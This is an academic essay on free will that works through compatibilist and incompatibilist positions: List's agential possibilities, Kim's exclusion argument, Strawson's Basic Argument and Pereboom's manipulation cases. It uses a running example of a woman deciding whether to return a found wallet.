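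A pianist without a piano raises a better objection. Vihvelin distinguishes a narrow ability, which consists of a person's skills and psychological capacities, from a wide ability, which also requires the means and opportunity to use them. A pianist on a desert island has only the narrow ability to play. Compatibilists can say that Anna had both kinds of ability to keep the wallet, since it was in her hand and nobody was watching. Incompatibilists will reply that she had no opportunity to keep it if the past and the laws together ruled that out. To answer them, a dispositionalist has to explain why the past or the laws don't limit her opportunities the way a missing piano limits a pianist's. The dispositionalist therefore still has to reject line 4 or line 6, but dispositions supply a reason for rejecting one of them, because when we test whether something has a disposition, we keep its internal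 make-up the same and vary its situation, without requiring the whole history of the universe to stay as it was.

### List's two levels

Christian List thinks a determined agent can do otherwise in a stronger sense. He accepts that free will requires more than one course of action to be really possible for the agent. But he argues that physical determinism concerns what is *physically* possible and leaves open what is possible for agents.

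To see how this could work, imagine a simplified world in which the station can be in only three physical states at nine o'clock, and the only law leads from each of them to exactly one state at ten past nine.

| Physical state at 9:00 | Anna's mental state at 9:00 | Physical state at 9:10 | What Anna does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Torn between honesty and the rent | 4 | Returns the wallet |
| 2 | Torn between honesty and the rent | 5 | Keeps the wallet |
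| 3 | Has not noticed the wallet | 6 | Catches her train |

The physical world is deterministic, because state 1 always leads to state 4, state 2 to state 5 and state 3 to state 6. Anna's mental states supervene on the physical states, since no physical state appears with two different mental states. But states 1 and 2 realise the same mental state, being torn. The world is therefore indeterministic when described only in terms of what Anna thinks and does, because she sometimes returns the wallet after being torn and sometimes keeps it.

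List defines possibility separately for each level. A history is physically possible at nine o'clock if it matches the actual physical history up to that time. If the actual state is 1, only one history matches. An action is "agentially possible" if it belongs to a history that matches the actual agential history up to that time. The agential history is the history of agents and their surroundings as described by a theory of human behaviour. Two histories match it, and Anna keeps the wallet in one of them. Her keeping it was therefore agentially possible, although it was physically impossible.

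List's view differs from older forms of compatibilism. As Sekatskaya (2024) explains in *Supervenient fixity and agential possibilities*, classical compatibilists consider worlds in which the agent's psychological state is different. They ask, for example, what Anna would have done if she had wanted the money more. List keeps her psychological state the same and varies the physical state that realises it.

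One of List's two reasons for thinking that agential possibility is what matters to free will comes from science. He holds that we should believe in whatever our best theories of a subject require. Economists and psychologists explain behavior by supposing that people choose from several options, and adding or removing an option can change the prediction even if nobody would have picked it. In *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, List compares people who look for free will in physics to someone who denies that unemployment exists because it doesn't appear in quantum mechanics.

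List's other reason concerns the meaning of "can". The linguist Angelika Kratzer argued that "can" always means "can, in view of" something, which speakers usually leave unstated. In her example, a judge asks whether a murderer could have acted otherwise. A professor answers that, given the whole situation, including all the man's dispositions, he could not. Kratzer thinks the professor has misunderstood the question, because the judge probably meant "given such and such aspects of the situation". List likewise thinks that when we say Brutus could have chosen not to murder Caesar, we mean in view of Brutus's capacities as an agent, not the complete physical history of the world.

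In *What's wrong with the consequence argument*, List concludes that van Inwagen makes a category mistake. P and L belong to the physical level, but N concerns what agents have a choice about, and List thinks it makes no sense to combine N with P and L.

In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) applies his account to AI systems. He argues that a system has free will if the best explanation of its behaviour treats it as an agent that has goals, chooses between alternatives and controls what it does. He thinks a system's deterministic algorithms do not rule out these alternatives, because he looks for them at the level of agency.

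### Whether the levels can be kept apart

Birch (2020), in *Free Will and the Cross-Level Consequence Argument*, denies that it is a category mistake to say that people have or lack a choice about physical events. People sensibly say that they can try to stop a virus from spreading but cannot stop it from mutating, and a mutation is a physical event. Cyr and Gilley similarly remark that someone may or may not have a choice about whether there is an electron in a particle collider.

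Birch then rebuilds the Consequence Argument in List's own framework. He adds a statement, Ψ, of how mental facts supervene on physical facts. Determinism and supervenience together imply □((P ∧ L ∧ Ψ) → Q). If nobody has a choice about P, L or Ψ, three uses of Beta lead to NQ. This version needs a principle connecting the levels, namely that nobody can do what is physically impossible given the actual past. Birch admits that a compatibilist could reject this principle, but he points out that List's definition of agential possibility leaves out the physical past, so it describes a compatibilist view without giving incompatibilists a reason to accept it. Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, also tries to connect the levels, with a probabilistic model in which physical determinism makes it impossible to do otherwise at the agential level.

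Suppose the station was actually in state 1 in the table. State 2 would also have left Anna torn and led her to keep the wallet, but the station was not in that state. Cyr and Gilley compare her to someone playing a video game who reaches a point where two outcomes seem possible, then discovers that a hidden line of code already guarantees one of them. With a different line of code, the screen would have looked the same but the other outcome would have followed. They think the player should conclude that she had no real alternative.

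They therefore argue that List tacitly gives up the fixity of the past or of the laws. The law stays the same in the table, so he gives up the fixity of the past. Anna would have kept the wallet only if the earlier physical state had been different, which is what multiple pasts compatibilists say.

In *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, List had already answered a related objection, that indeterminism at a higher level only reflects our ignorance of the physical details. He argues that whether the mental level is deterministic depends on whether one *mental* state fixes the next, so facts about physical states are irrelevant. He adds that there may be no bottom level. He and Marcus Pivato described a possible world with endless levels, alternately deterministic and indeterministic, and it would make no sense to ask whether such a world was deterministic overall.

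These replies support List's claim that determinism can hold at one level and fail at another, but they don't remove the difficulty about Anna. Her being torn leaves both actions open, but she was also in state 1, and an incompatibilist wants to know what she could do given both facts. List has to say that being in state 1 doesn't limit what she can do. His views about science and the word "can" give him some reason to say so, and Cyr and Gilley seem too severe in suggesting that he offers none. But these are reasons to reject line 4, and they don't support the claim that the argument makes no sense.

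List's view also faces a problem that other compatibilists avoid. If Anna's whole psychological state left open what she would do, her choice looks like a matter of luck, as it does on Kane's theory. List replies that having several options isn't the same as choosing at random, since she may fully endorse the option she takes. This is true, but if she was as torn in state 2 as in state 1, her endorsement at nine o'clock doesn't explain why she returned the wallet rather than keeping it.

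### Two other quick replies

Cyr and Gilley raise the same objection to Scott Sehon and Ned Markosian, who also think that one overlooked fact removes the threat of determinism.

Sehon (2016) thinks we explain actions by their goals, not their causes. If Jane goes to a café to meet a friend, he thinks that goal explains her action whether or not a desire caused her legs to move. He counts an action as free to the extent that such an explanation makes sense of it. Sehon considers two readings of the claim that the past and the laws of nature "completely fix" what Jane does. If it means that they completely explain her action, he thinks it is false, because her goal explains it too. If it means only that they causally explain her action, he thinks it doesn't show that she lacked control.

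But determinism, as van Inwagen defines it, is about entailment, not explanation. The past and the laws can entail that Jane goes to the café, whatever best explains her trip. Cyr and Gilley illustrate the problem with a case from Mele. Martians take control of Norm's body and use rays to make it carry out whatever he intends, so he notices nothing. His goals can explain what he does, and if he had intended something else, the Martians would have made his body do that. Yet given his actual intentions and the rays, he seems unable to do anything else.

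Markosian (2012) combines agent causation with determinism. In his example, Yasmin asks Imran for the salt and he passes it. Earlier events caused Imran's action, but Markosian thinks that Imran also caused it, and that causation by an agent cannot be reduced to causation by events. He concludes that Beta is invalid. In his view, nobody has a choice about the remote past or about the fact that it leads to Imran's action, but the action is still partly up to Imran because he is one of its causes.

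In the Consequence Argument, "up to him" means that Imran has a choice between alternatives. He may well be a cause of what he does, but that doesn't give him an alternative if the past and the laws entail that he passes the salt. Cyr and Gilley find it puzzling that Markosian answers the argument at all, since he denies that moral responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise.

### What each side must give up

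The repaired version of Beta is hard to reject, so the remaining dispute is over whether determinism is true, whether the two premises are true, and how much the conclusion matters.

Libertarians accept the premises and the rules but reject determinism, so their belief in free will depends partly on physics. They also face the luck objection. Incompatibilists who accept determinism must also accept line 7 and conclude that nobody could ever have done otherwise, even in the most ordinary decisions.

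Compatibilists who think that Anna could have kept the wallet must reject the fixity of the past or the fixity of the laws. They must accept that people are often able to do things they would have done only if the past or the laws had been different, though not that anyone can alter the past or work miracles. Lewis's distinction makes this much easier to believe, and the dispositional accounts explain what such an ability might consist in. But someone who starts out thinking that the actual past limits what we can do can keep that belief without contradiction. Fischer's semicompatibilism doesn't require accepting such abilities, but it needs a separate argument that responsibility doesn't require alternatives.

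None of the premises mentions the mind. P describes a world without people, L states the laws of nature, and Q could describe either a landslide or a decision. Birch's version does mention the mind, but only to state that mental facts supervene on physical ones, which Descartes would have denied. So the Consequence Argument does not depend on dualism. Someone who holds the dualism diagnosis could still say that the premises appeal to us because we imagine the past and the laws as outside forces that compel Anna. But to show that a premise is false, they would need an account of laws, of abilities or of what would have happened if Anna had acted differently, and the fact that Anna is physical does not provide one.

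## Whether physical causes leave the agent anything to do

Even if the Consequence Argument is sound and Anna had no alternative to returning the wallet, she may still have returned it because she wanted the owner to have it. Physicalism seems to threaten this more basic claim that she acted because of what she wanted. If nerves and muscles account for every movement of her body, her desire may play no part in causing them. This threat does not depend on determinism, because it would be the same if some nerves fired by chance.

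### Actions as movements with the right causes

One reply is that Anna's wanting is among the causes of the movement. *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson, 2001) gives the classic defence of this view. When the first of these essays appeared in 1963, Ryle and many philosophers influenced by Wittgenstein thought that a reason makes sense of an action without causing it.

Davidson agreed that reasons make sense of actions. On his account, Anna's reason for walking to the house consists of an attitude (her wish that the owner get the wallet back) and a belief (that walking there will achieve this). Together they show why the walk seemed worthwhile to her. But she might also have wanted exercise and believed the walk would provide it. That reason would make sense of the walk too, yet it may not be why she went. Davidson argued that we can explain the difference only by saying she went *because*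 of one reason and not the other, and he knew of no good account of this "because" that left out causation.

His view led to the causal theory that Frankfurt opposed, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* calls the standard theory. It requires the agent's beliefs and desires both to cause a movement and to make it reasonable from her point of view. An action can be intentional under one description but not another. Someone who flips a switch to light a room may also alert a prowler without knowing it, and Davidson counts this as one action with several descriptions.

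*On deviant causal chains* points out that the loosening of the nervous climber's grip meets both requirements, so the theory needs something more. Similarly, suppose the owner comes back to the station, and Anna's wish to hand over the wallet flusters her so much that she drops it at the owner's feet. Her wish has caused what she wished for, but she has not given the wallet back intentionally.

Sometimes the causal chain goes wrong outside the body. In an example Davidson takes from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at someone and misses by a mile, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. David Armstrong proposed that the result must come about roughly as the agent reasoned it would. This solves the pig case, since the man's plan relied on a bullet, but not the climber's, where the chain goes wrong between his desire and his hand. We could also require that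 the climber's desire first make him want to loosen his grip, but that want might itself loosen his grip by unnerving him. Davidson concluded that an action must be "caused in the right way" and despaired of saying what the right way is.

Deviant causal chains also defeated Davidson's attempt to analyse freedom. He considered the proposal that Anna can keep the wallet intentionally if she would keep it given desires and beliefs that made keeping it reasonable. Chisholm's question of whether she could have performed the earlier action does not arise here, because acquiring a desire is not an action. But such desires might make her keep the wallet by accident, for example by startling her into clutching it. Davidson still thought that freedom to act is a causal power, though one that nobody can define without using the notion of intention. He added that whether a person could have had the relevant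 desire is irrelevant except in special circumstances, which would have to include Danielle's inability to want the blond puppy.

The missing definition gives a physicalist no reason to bring back the soul, because Davidson's account still mentions only attitudes, beliefs, actions and the relations between them. But the account does not fully explain what makes Anna's handing over the wallet an action and her dropping it a mere happening.

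### The disappearing agent

Some critics think the trouble is more basic, because the standard theory describes events in Anna and never mentions her doing anything. David Velleman raised this difficulty in his 1992 paper "What Happens When Someone Acts?", describing it as the problem "of finding an agent at work amid the workings of the mind" (quoted in Hornsby's *Agency and Alienation*). Velleman thought that in full-blooded action an agent forms an intention by considering her reasons and carries it out by moving her body. In the standard theory, the reasons seem to produce the intention, and the intention the movement, without her help.

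Velleman's own solution was that a mental state, the desire to act in accordance with reasons, plays the agent's part. Hornsby (2004) argues in *Agency and Actions* that no such addition can help, because the standard theory is wrong to look for agency in a class of events. For example, someone might decide not to take a chocolate and keep her hand still, or let the telephone ring because she doesn't want to be disturbed. In both cases she does something intentionally and for a reason, but she makes no bodily movement for the reason to cause.

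Hornsby also describes a woman who spoils a show to take revenge on its producer. She may have put a sleeping tablet in the star's drink, or she may simply have failed to turn up. Her desire for revenge explains what she did equally well in both cases, but only in the first is there a movement that was her spoiling the show. Hornsby concludes that we should explain why a *person* did something, not why a movement occurred. She accepts that "she did it because she wanted revenge" is a causal explanation, but rejects the idea that the desire is one item inside the woman that causes another, the movement.

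The examples show that the standard theory is too narrow. They do less damage to the idea that wants have effects, since even keeping still can depend on what a person wants. If the complaint is only that the theory mentions Anna's states and leaves out Anna, Hobart's answer applies: her wanting something is a fact about her, not a separate event that happens next to her. Insisting on a further Anna behind all her wants would bring back the diagram with "Me" and "Physics" as rival causes. Hornsby does not insist on this. She thinks we should stop searching for the agent among the workings of the mind and look instead at the agent's place in the world. Steward's appeal to the whole animal follows the same line of thought.

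### Kim's exclusion argument

Davidson and Hornsby both assume that what people want helps to explain what they do. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that many physicalists are not entitled to this assumption. His target was non-reductive physicalism, the view that mental properties are distinct from physical ones but supervene on them and have effects of their own. List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, set out a simple version of his argument. Applied to Anna, it runs:

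1. Anna's intention to return the wallet causes her to walk to the owner's house. (supposition)
2. The walk has a sufficient physical cause, which is the neural state on which her intention supervenes. (causal closure)
3. Having the intention is a different property from being in that neural state. (distinctness)
4. If a property is sufficient for an effect, no distinct property that supervenes on it also causes that effect, unless the effect is overdetermined. (exclusion)
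5. Anna's walk is not overdetermined, as a death is when two bullets strike the heart at once. (no overdetermination)
6. So her intention does not cause her walk, which contradicts step 1.

This is a more careful version of Malcolm's worry that the man would have climbed the ladder "regardless" of what he wanted. It requires no premise about the distant past, and it does not require a soul, because step 3 distinguishes between properties rather than things. A dictionary is one object with both a weight and a number of pages, and Anna can likewise be one physical organism with both neural and mental properties. Kim's argument applies to her as long as these properties are distinct. Most physicalists since the 1970s have thought they are, because different patterns of neural activity could realise the same intention.

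If the conclusion were true, no intention would ever move a body and nobody would act at all, which would be worse than a loss of free will. The argument would also apply to much besides minds, since genes, earthquakes and rises in interest rates supervene on physical states in the same way. This makes it likely that one of the steps is false, but does not show which.

### Identity

Kim wanted physicalists to give up step 3. If Anna's intention is identical to her neural state, there is only one cause, so there is no competition between causes. The drawback is that creatures with very different brains could not share an intention, and perhaps Anna herself could not have the same intention on two days if different neurons were involved.

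Davidson's anomalous monism avoids this consequence by identifying particular mental events, rather than mental properties, with physical ones. He held that each mental event is a physical event, although no strict laws connect events under their mental descriptions. Anna's decision is then a brain event, and it causes her walk just as other brain events cause movements. But this leaves open which of the event's properties matter. When a heavy dictionary breaks a shelf, it does so because of its weight, not its definitions. Anna's decision may likewise move her legs only because of its electrical properties, and not because it is a decision to return a wallet. Kim's argument is about properties, so it can be applied here too.

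### The pigeon and the red target

Stephen Yablo attacked the exclusion principle itself. Suppose someone has trained a pigeon to peck only at red things, and it pecks at a scarlet target. The target's being scarlet is sufficient for the pecking, and its being red supervenes on its being scarlet, so by step 4 the redness did not cause anything. This is surely wrong. If anything, the redness is the better candidate for the cause, because the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson target.

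Yablo explained this by saying that a cause must be *proportional* to its effect, specific enough to bring it about but no more specific. List and Menzies give the example of a drug that cures an illness at any regular dose of 150 milligrams or more. A patient takes exactly 150 milligrams and recovers. Taking at least 150 is proportional to the recovery. Taking more than 50 is not specific enough, because 100 would have failed. Taking exactly 150 is too specific, because 200 would also have worked.

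Yablo thought that a mental state stands to its neural realiser roughly as red stands to scarlet. The comparison has a weakness. It is logically impossible for something to be scarlet without being red, but many physicalists think it is impossible for a brain like Anna's to exist without her intention only in worlds sufficiently like ours. The point about proportion may still hold without the comparison if we can state it in terms of what would have happened in different circumstances.

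### What made the difference to Anna's walk

On James Woodward's interventionist theory of causation, one variable causes another if an intervention that changed the first would change the second. An intervention is a change from outside that affects the second variable only through the first, such as a doctor's random choice of which patients get a drug. Woodward accepts that this does not define causation in wholly non-causal terms, because "intervention" is itself a causal notion. But the theory fits how scientists establish causes and why people care about them, which is mainly that people can use causes to control their effects.

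List, whose two-level account of alternative possibilities concerns a different question, and Peter Menzies turned this general approach into a test that does not require Woodward's particular theory. A property makes the difference to an effect if two counterfactuals are true. In all the closest situations where the property is present, the effect is present, and in all the closest situations where it is absent, the effect is absent. "Closest" means most like the actual situation in the respects that matter. Let M be Anna's intention to return the wallet, let N be the exact pattern of neural firing that realised it, and let B be her walk to the owner's house. Two of the counterfactuals concern the intention:

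(1a) If Anna had intended to return the wallet, she would have walked to the house.

(1b) If Anna had not intended to return the wallet, she would not have walked to the house.

The other two concern the neural pattern:

(2a) If N had occurred, she would have walked to the house.

(2b) If N had not occurred, she would not have walked to the house.

On Lewis's usual theory of counterfactuals, (1a) and (2a) are automatically true, because Anna did have the intention, N did occur and she did walk. List and Menzies instead count situations that differ only trivially from the actual one as equally close, so (1a) is true only if she also walks in those situations.

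Statements (1a), (1b) and (2a) all seem to be true. But the smallest change that would have prevented N is one neuron firing a thousandth of a second later. The resulting pattern would still have realised her intention to return the wallet, and she would still have walked to the house, so (2b) is false. Her intention made the difference to her walk, and its exact neural realiser did not, although it was sufficient for the walk. List and Menzies call this "downwards exclusion", because a higher-level cause excludes a lower-level one.

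The test can also give the opposite result. Imagine a scanner that sounds an alarm if and only if it detects exactly N. Anna's intention did not make the difference to the alarm, because she could easily have had the same intention with a slightly different pattern, and the alarm would not have sounded. Here N excludes M, as Kim expected. Both M and N make the difference when (1a) and (1b) are true but Anna stays on the bench in the closest situations where a *different* pattern realises the intention. List and Menzies prove that the two causes can coexist only under this condition. Whether the exclusion principle holds therefore depends on the system in question, and analysing the concept of a cause is not enough to establish it.

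In most ordinary cases, they think, the connection between an intention and an action is "realisation-insensitive", meaning that it would survive small changes in the neurons. They borrow an example from Woodward. Richard Andersen and colleagues recorded individual neurons in a part of monkeys' brains that encodes plans to reach. A computer program used the neurons' average firing rates to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for. It was right 67.5 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. Many different sequences of firing produce the same average rate. The program's accuracy is therefore good evidence that the averages carry much of the information about where the monkey intends to reach, though it does not prove that finer details never matter.

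### Objections to the test

A critic may say that the defence gives up causal closure, because if N did not cause Anna's walk, the walk seems to have no physical cause. But her brain has other physical properties, such as an average firing rate, which could pass the test along with the intention if the two always changed together in nearby situations. The walk would then have a physical cause that does not compete with the intention, and closure would hold. One might even identify the intention with the firing rate, which would bring back the identity theory in a more plausible form, with intentions as fairly general patterns of neural activity.

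Another critic may ask for a test that changes the intention while keeping the brain exactly the same. Supervenience makes that impossible, so the request is unreasonable if physicalism is true, though reasonable if dualism is. Suppose Anna's brain moved her legs and also produced, as a by-product, an intention in her soul. God could then delete the intention without changing her brain, and her legs would still carry her to the house. When assessing List and Menzies' counterfactuals, we are not supposed to infer a missing cause from a missing effect, so (1b) would be false for this soul. A non-reductive physicalist therefore has a reply to Kim that this kind of dualist lacks.

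The test is also too strict to be a complete theory of causation. It implies that a dose of exactly 150 milligrams did not cure the patient who took it, which is odd. And if Black is waiting to make Jones kill Smith, Smith would have died even if Jones had not decided to kill him, yet Jones's decision surely caused the death. List and Menzies set aside cases with backup causes. Davidson's essay on freedom suggests handling this one by saying that whether Jones kills Smith intentionally still depends on Jones, even though whether he kills him does not. Still, Anna's case at the station involved no backup cause like Black, and a physicalist needs only a sufficient test to show that her intention had an effect.

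Kim's own answer was that the causation at issue is *production*, in which the cause generates its effect, rather than difference-making. He thought production was a stronger relation than any counterfactual. He could say that the firing of the nerves produces the contraction of Anna's muscles, whatever is true in nearby situations. List and Menzies complain that Kim never explains production and that Elizabeth Anscombe, on whom he relies, treats it as basic. Woodward suggested that it might mean being sufficient for an effect across a wide range of conditions. But a man's taking a contraceptive pill is sufficient for his not getting pregnant, and the pill does not cause this. The example defeats one definition of production without showing that production does not exist, and most people who watch a hammer break a vase will think they have seen a case of it.

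### Whether physics contains pushes

The philosopher of physics Jenann Ismael gives a reason to doubt that production can do what Kim needs. In *Freedom Compulsion and Causation* (2007), she argues that our ordinary idea of a cause includes compulsion. When we learn that the basic laws are deterministic, we read them causally and imagine that conditions at the beginning of the universe force us to act as we do. Like Hume, she thinks that the idea of compulsion comes from our own experience and that we have no right to project it onto the regularities in nature.

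In *Causation, Free Will, and Naturalism*, Ismael supports this with the history of science. People first thought of causes as pushing and pulling. Physics has since moved to equations that relate the values of quantities at different times, without describing anything as compelling anything else. In classical mechanics, these equations don't single out a direction of influence. Given the laws, the complete state of the world this evening entails its state in 1900, just as its state in 1900 entails its state this evening. Nobody infers that this evening forces 1900 to be as it was, so entailment alone can't explain why the past seems to push Anna.

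Ismael argues that causes reappear when we ask what would happen if someone intervened in one part of a system. We can ask this as sensibly about intentions as about neurons. If she is right, the physicalist who worries about exclusion is wrong to contrast a mental cause that "merely" makes a difference with a physical cause that produces its effect, because fundamental physics does not supply causes of the second kind. Kim could reply that production is real at the level of nerves and muscles even though it does not appear in the basic equations. But he would then be accepting that something can be a genuine cause without appearing in fundamental physics, and it would be hard to accept this for nerves and deny it for intentions.

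Ismael's argument is less effective against the Consequence Argument, because an incompatibilist can agree that the past does not push anyone and still hold that Anna can do only what is consistent with the past.

### From mental causation to compatibilism

Sara Bernstein and Jessica Wilson think that the problems of free will and mental causation are two cases of a single problem, which they call mental "quausation", from the Latin *qua*, meaning "as". The problem is whether a mental event can have effects *as* the kind of event it is, such as a pain, a thought about a wallet or a free decision. They compare the hard determinist to the eliminativist, who responds to the success of physics by denying that mental states exist. The compatibilist who accepts determinism resembles the non-reductive physicalist, since both accept the lower-level or earlier conditions and keep the mental phenomenon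 too.

Bernstein and Wilson use the comparison against hard determinism, and it might put pressure on a physicalist. Suppose she rejects Kim's argument because Anna's intention can still have an effect when a neural condition is sufficient. She can hardly go on to argue that Anna's decision did nothing because conditions in 1900 were sufficient for the walk. That argument is weaker than Kim's, because his principle concerns two properties present at the same time. Earlier and later causes in a chain do not normally compete, just as the first domino in a row does not stop the ninth from knocking over the tenth.

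But few careful incompatibilists argue this way. Van Inwagen denies that a determined Anna had a choice, and Pereboom denies that she would deserve praise, but both can agree that her intention caused her walk. The replies to Kim do not address these claims. Statement (1b) implies that she would have stayed away from the house if she had lacked the intention, not that she was able to lack it. Proportionality does not help either, because a neural pattern is a way of having an intention, as scarlet is a way of being red, but the state of the world in 1900 is not a way of deciding anything. A physicalist who believes in mental causation therefore has to reject one bad argument for incompatibilism but may still accept the better ones.

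Libertarian physicalists need mental causation as well. Kane rejects determinism, but he still has to answer Kim. If the activity of Anna's neurons leaves no causal role for her reasons, it doesn't matter whether some of that activity is undetermined.

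## Whether an agent must be the ultimate source of its actions

Even if Anna's wish to help the owner caused her to walk to the house, there remains the worry that the ultimate source of her action lies in conditions that existed before her birth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy turns this worry into an argument:

1. A person acts of her own free will only if she is the ultimate source of her action.
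2. If determinism is true, nobody is the ultimate source of any action.
3. So if determinism is true, nobody acts of her own free will.

An agent is the ultimate source of an action only if something necessary for the action originates in her and nothing outside her was already sufficient for it. Compatibilists rarely deny line 2, so most reject line 1. The argument has no premise about alternatives, so Frankfurt's case of Jones and Black does not affect it. Pereboom, like Frankfurt, rejects the principle of alternate possibilities, and he bases his incompatibilism on sourcehood instead.

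### The Basic Argument

Galen Strawson thinks that nobody could have ultimate responsibility, whether or not determinism is true. His "Basic Argument", which he sets out in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* (Strawson, 1994), is a regress. Applied to Anna, it runs:

1. Anna returned the wallet for reasons, so what she did depended on how she was mentally, including what she valued.
2. To be truly responsible for returning it, she must be truly responsible for being that way, at least in some respects.
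3. To be truly responsible for being that way, she must have consciously chosen to be so and succeeded.
4. She could have made that choice for reasons only if she already had values to guide it.
5. She must then be truly responsible for those earlier values, so she must have chosen them too, guided by still earlier ones.
6. The same reasoning applies to every earlier set of values, so she would have to have completed an infinite series of choices, which is impossible.
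7. So Anna is not truly responsible for returning the wallet.

Strawson accepts that people can change themselves. Anna may once have resolved to be more honest and succeeded. But her wish to change and her success depended on what heredity and upbringing had already made of her. Chance would not help either. Strawson asks why someone whose character improves through an undetermined effort of the kind Kane describes is not merely lucky.

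Strawson also considers a self that is independent of a person's character and motives and surveys them before deciding. This self would decide as it does because of how *it* is, or partly by chance, so it would have to be responsible for how it is, and the regress would start again. Strawson writes of a "self" rather than a soul, but the same argument would apply to a Cartesian soul. In a note to *The Bounds of Freedom*, he adds that reincarnation would only move the problem back to earlier lives.

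The argument therefore applies to dualists as much as to physicalists, and pointing out that Anna is part of the physical world does not answer it. The dualism diagnosis might still explain why people believe they have ultimate responsibility, if they imagine a self behind their character that escapes the regress, but it would not explain what is wrong with the argument that they lack it.

Strawson defines "true" responsibility as the kind that, if we had it, would at least make sense of the idea that eternal torment in hell could be a just punishment. He thinks atheists also believe in this kind of responsibility, because of ordinary experiences of choice. Suppose you are about to spend your last ten pounds on a cake when you see someone collecting for Oxfam outside the shop. What you do seems entirely up to you, even if you believe in determinism.

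Step 2 is the doubtful one. On Hobart's view, we praise Anna for returning the wallet, not for having made her character, and compatibilists can say the same about blame. Strawson replies that Kant and Sartre, among others, accepted that we must be responsible for what we are. But he admits that people also have a strong tendency to feel that being fully aware of a choice is enough to make them responsible for it. Hartman argues in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* that common sense both supports and contradicts the requirement of self-creation, and that the Basic Argument is unsound.

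Strawson's argument shows that nobody has made herself from nothing. It does not establish his conclusion that punishing people for their actions is exactly as just as punishing them for their natural hair colour, because someone's decision to keep a wallet can respond to reasons and her hair colour cannot. In *The Bounds of Freedom*, he accepts that people can rightly be held fully responsible in an important compatibilist sense. He denies only that this is the unqualified responsibility most people believe in.

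### Professor Plum and Ernie

Pereboom's argument starts from four cases, not from a demand for self-creation. In each case, Professor Plum decides to kill a woman called White for selfish reasons, and he meets the conditions that leading compatibilists have proposed. He has the will he wants to have, his desire is not irresistible, and he would have refrained if his reasons had been different in certain ways. He is often selfish but sometimes acts on moral reasons.

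- **Case 1:** Neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain by remote control. Just before he starts thinking about what to do, they press a button that makes his reasoning more selfish, knowing that he will then decide to kill White. Otherwise he would not have.
- **Case 2:** Plum's manipulators program him at the beginning of his life so that he will later reason selfishly and kill White, as they intend.
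- **Case 3:** Nobody programs Plum, but he grows up in a selfish society that trains him to reason in the same way.
- **Case 4:** Plum is an ordinary man in a deterministic world. He comes to reason in the same way and kills White without anyone having manipulated him.

Pereboom thinks Plum is clearly not responsible in Case 1. He then argues that no difference between one case and the next is relevant to responsibility, so Plum is not responsible in Case 4 either. Pereboom's explanation is that factors beyond Plum's control causally determine his decision in all four cases.

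Plum might not seem to be an agent at all if the neuroscientists controlled him from moment to moment. Pereboom links this objection to Demetriou's *The Soft-Line Solution to Pereboom's Four-Case Argument* (2010) and to others. In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, he therefore has the neuroscientists press the button only once, which pushes Plum towards selfishness. He compares the effect to that of a bad smell that makes someone judge others more harshly, or disappointing news that makes someone behave badly, neither of which stops a person from being an agent. Buckareff, in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, still thinks direct manipulation produces a deviant causal chain, so the victim does not act intentionally. This is plausible for constant control, but harder to believe about a single push.

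Mele's zygote argument removes even this interference. The goddess Diana knows the laws of her deterministic universe and its complete state. She wants a certain event to happen in thirty years, so she creates a zygote that she knows will grow into a man, Ernie, who will bring the event about. She never interferes with him afterwards. Many people judge that Ernie is not responsible for the action. But he seems to differ from other people in a deterministic world only in that somebody planned his life, and the argument's crucial premise is that this difference is irrelevant to responsibility.

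### Accepting that Plum is responsible

A "hard-line" reply accepts that the manipulated agent may be responsible. De Marco and Cyr explain in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (2024) that Michael McKenna reverses Pereboom's argument. He starts with Case 4, where an open-minded inquirer has no decisive reason to deny that Plum is responsible. If no relevant difference separates neighbouring cases, she should also suspend judgment about Cases 3, 2 and 1.

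This shows only that Pereboom cannot assume Plum isn't responsible. Pereboom replies that people who suspend judgment about ordinary determined agents may not have faced what determinism implies, and that the manipulation examples make those implications vivid. But he concedes that his argument cannot force anyone to agree, and that a compatibilist with different intuitions about the cases is not irrational.

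Another of Mele's cases shows most clearly why the hard line is difficult to accept. Sally is one of the kindest people on Earth. While she sleeps, psychologists erase her values and implant those of Chuck, a killer who deliberately trained himself to enjoy cruelty without reservation. Sally wakes up wanting to kill a neighbour, finds that the desire fits her new values, and kills him. Most people would blame Chuck for his murders, but would not blame Sally for killing her neighbour.

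McKenna softens the verdict by saying that Sally can be as responsible as Chuck for killing someone, although only Chuck is also responsible for his character. He compares her to religious converts and new parents, who change radically in ways they did not foresee or control. The comparison is imperfect, because converts and parents usually keep some of their old values and can use them to judge the new ones. The hard line is easier to accept in Ernie's case, since he has had thirty years to examine his values.

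### Looking for a difference

"Soft-line" replies accept that the manipulated agent is not responsible but deny that he is relevantly like an ordinary determined agent. On some of these replies, the difference is that manipulation gives people new attitudes without engaging their capacities to assess and revise their values. De Marco (2022), in *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing*, calls this bypassing, but the word has a narrower meaning here than in the claim that people's decisions make no difference to what they do. Sally's implanted values do influence her actions, although her own reflection played no part in her acquiring them.

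Bypassing of this kind cannot always be an excuse, because moods and smells influence everyone like this. Mele imagines Carl, who has resolved not to eat snacks. Someone uses subliminal messages to give him a resistible urge to snack about once a day, and he gives in about 5 per cent of the time. Carl still seems responsible for eating the snacks. Mele therefore excuses people only when bypassing suddenly and radically transforms values for which they were responsible, and leaves them with no old values that would support acting differently. This excuses Sally but not Carl. It does not excuse Ernie, because he had no earlier values for Diana to replace, and it probably does not excuse Plum in Case 1, since he was often selfish anyway.

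Other soft-line replies appeal to the manipulator. Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias (2017) use the interventionist theory of causation to define the *causal source* of an action. Roughly, it is the earlier factor whose connection with the action is most stable under changes in circumstances. If Plum had been kinder, neuroscientists intent on the same result would have made him more selfish to get it. So the neuroscientists are the source of Plum's decision, while Anna, whom nothing steers in this way, can be the source of hers even if determinism is true. This account makes Dennett's contrast between controllers and mere causes more precise and lets compatibilists require that agents be sources without requiring that they be *ultimate* sources.

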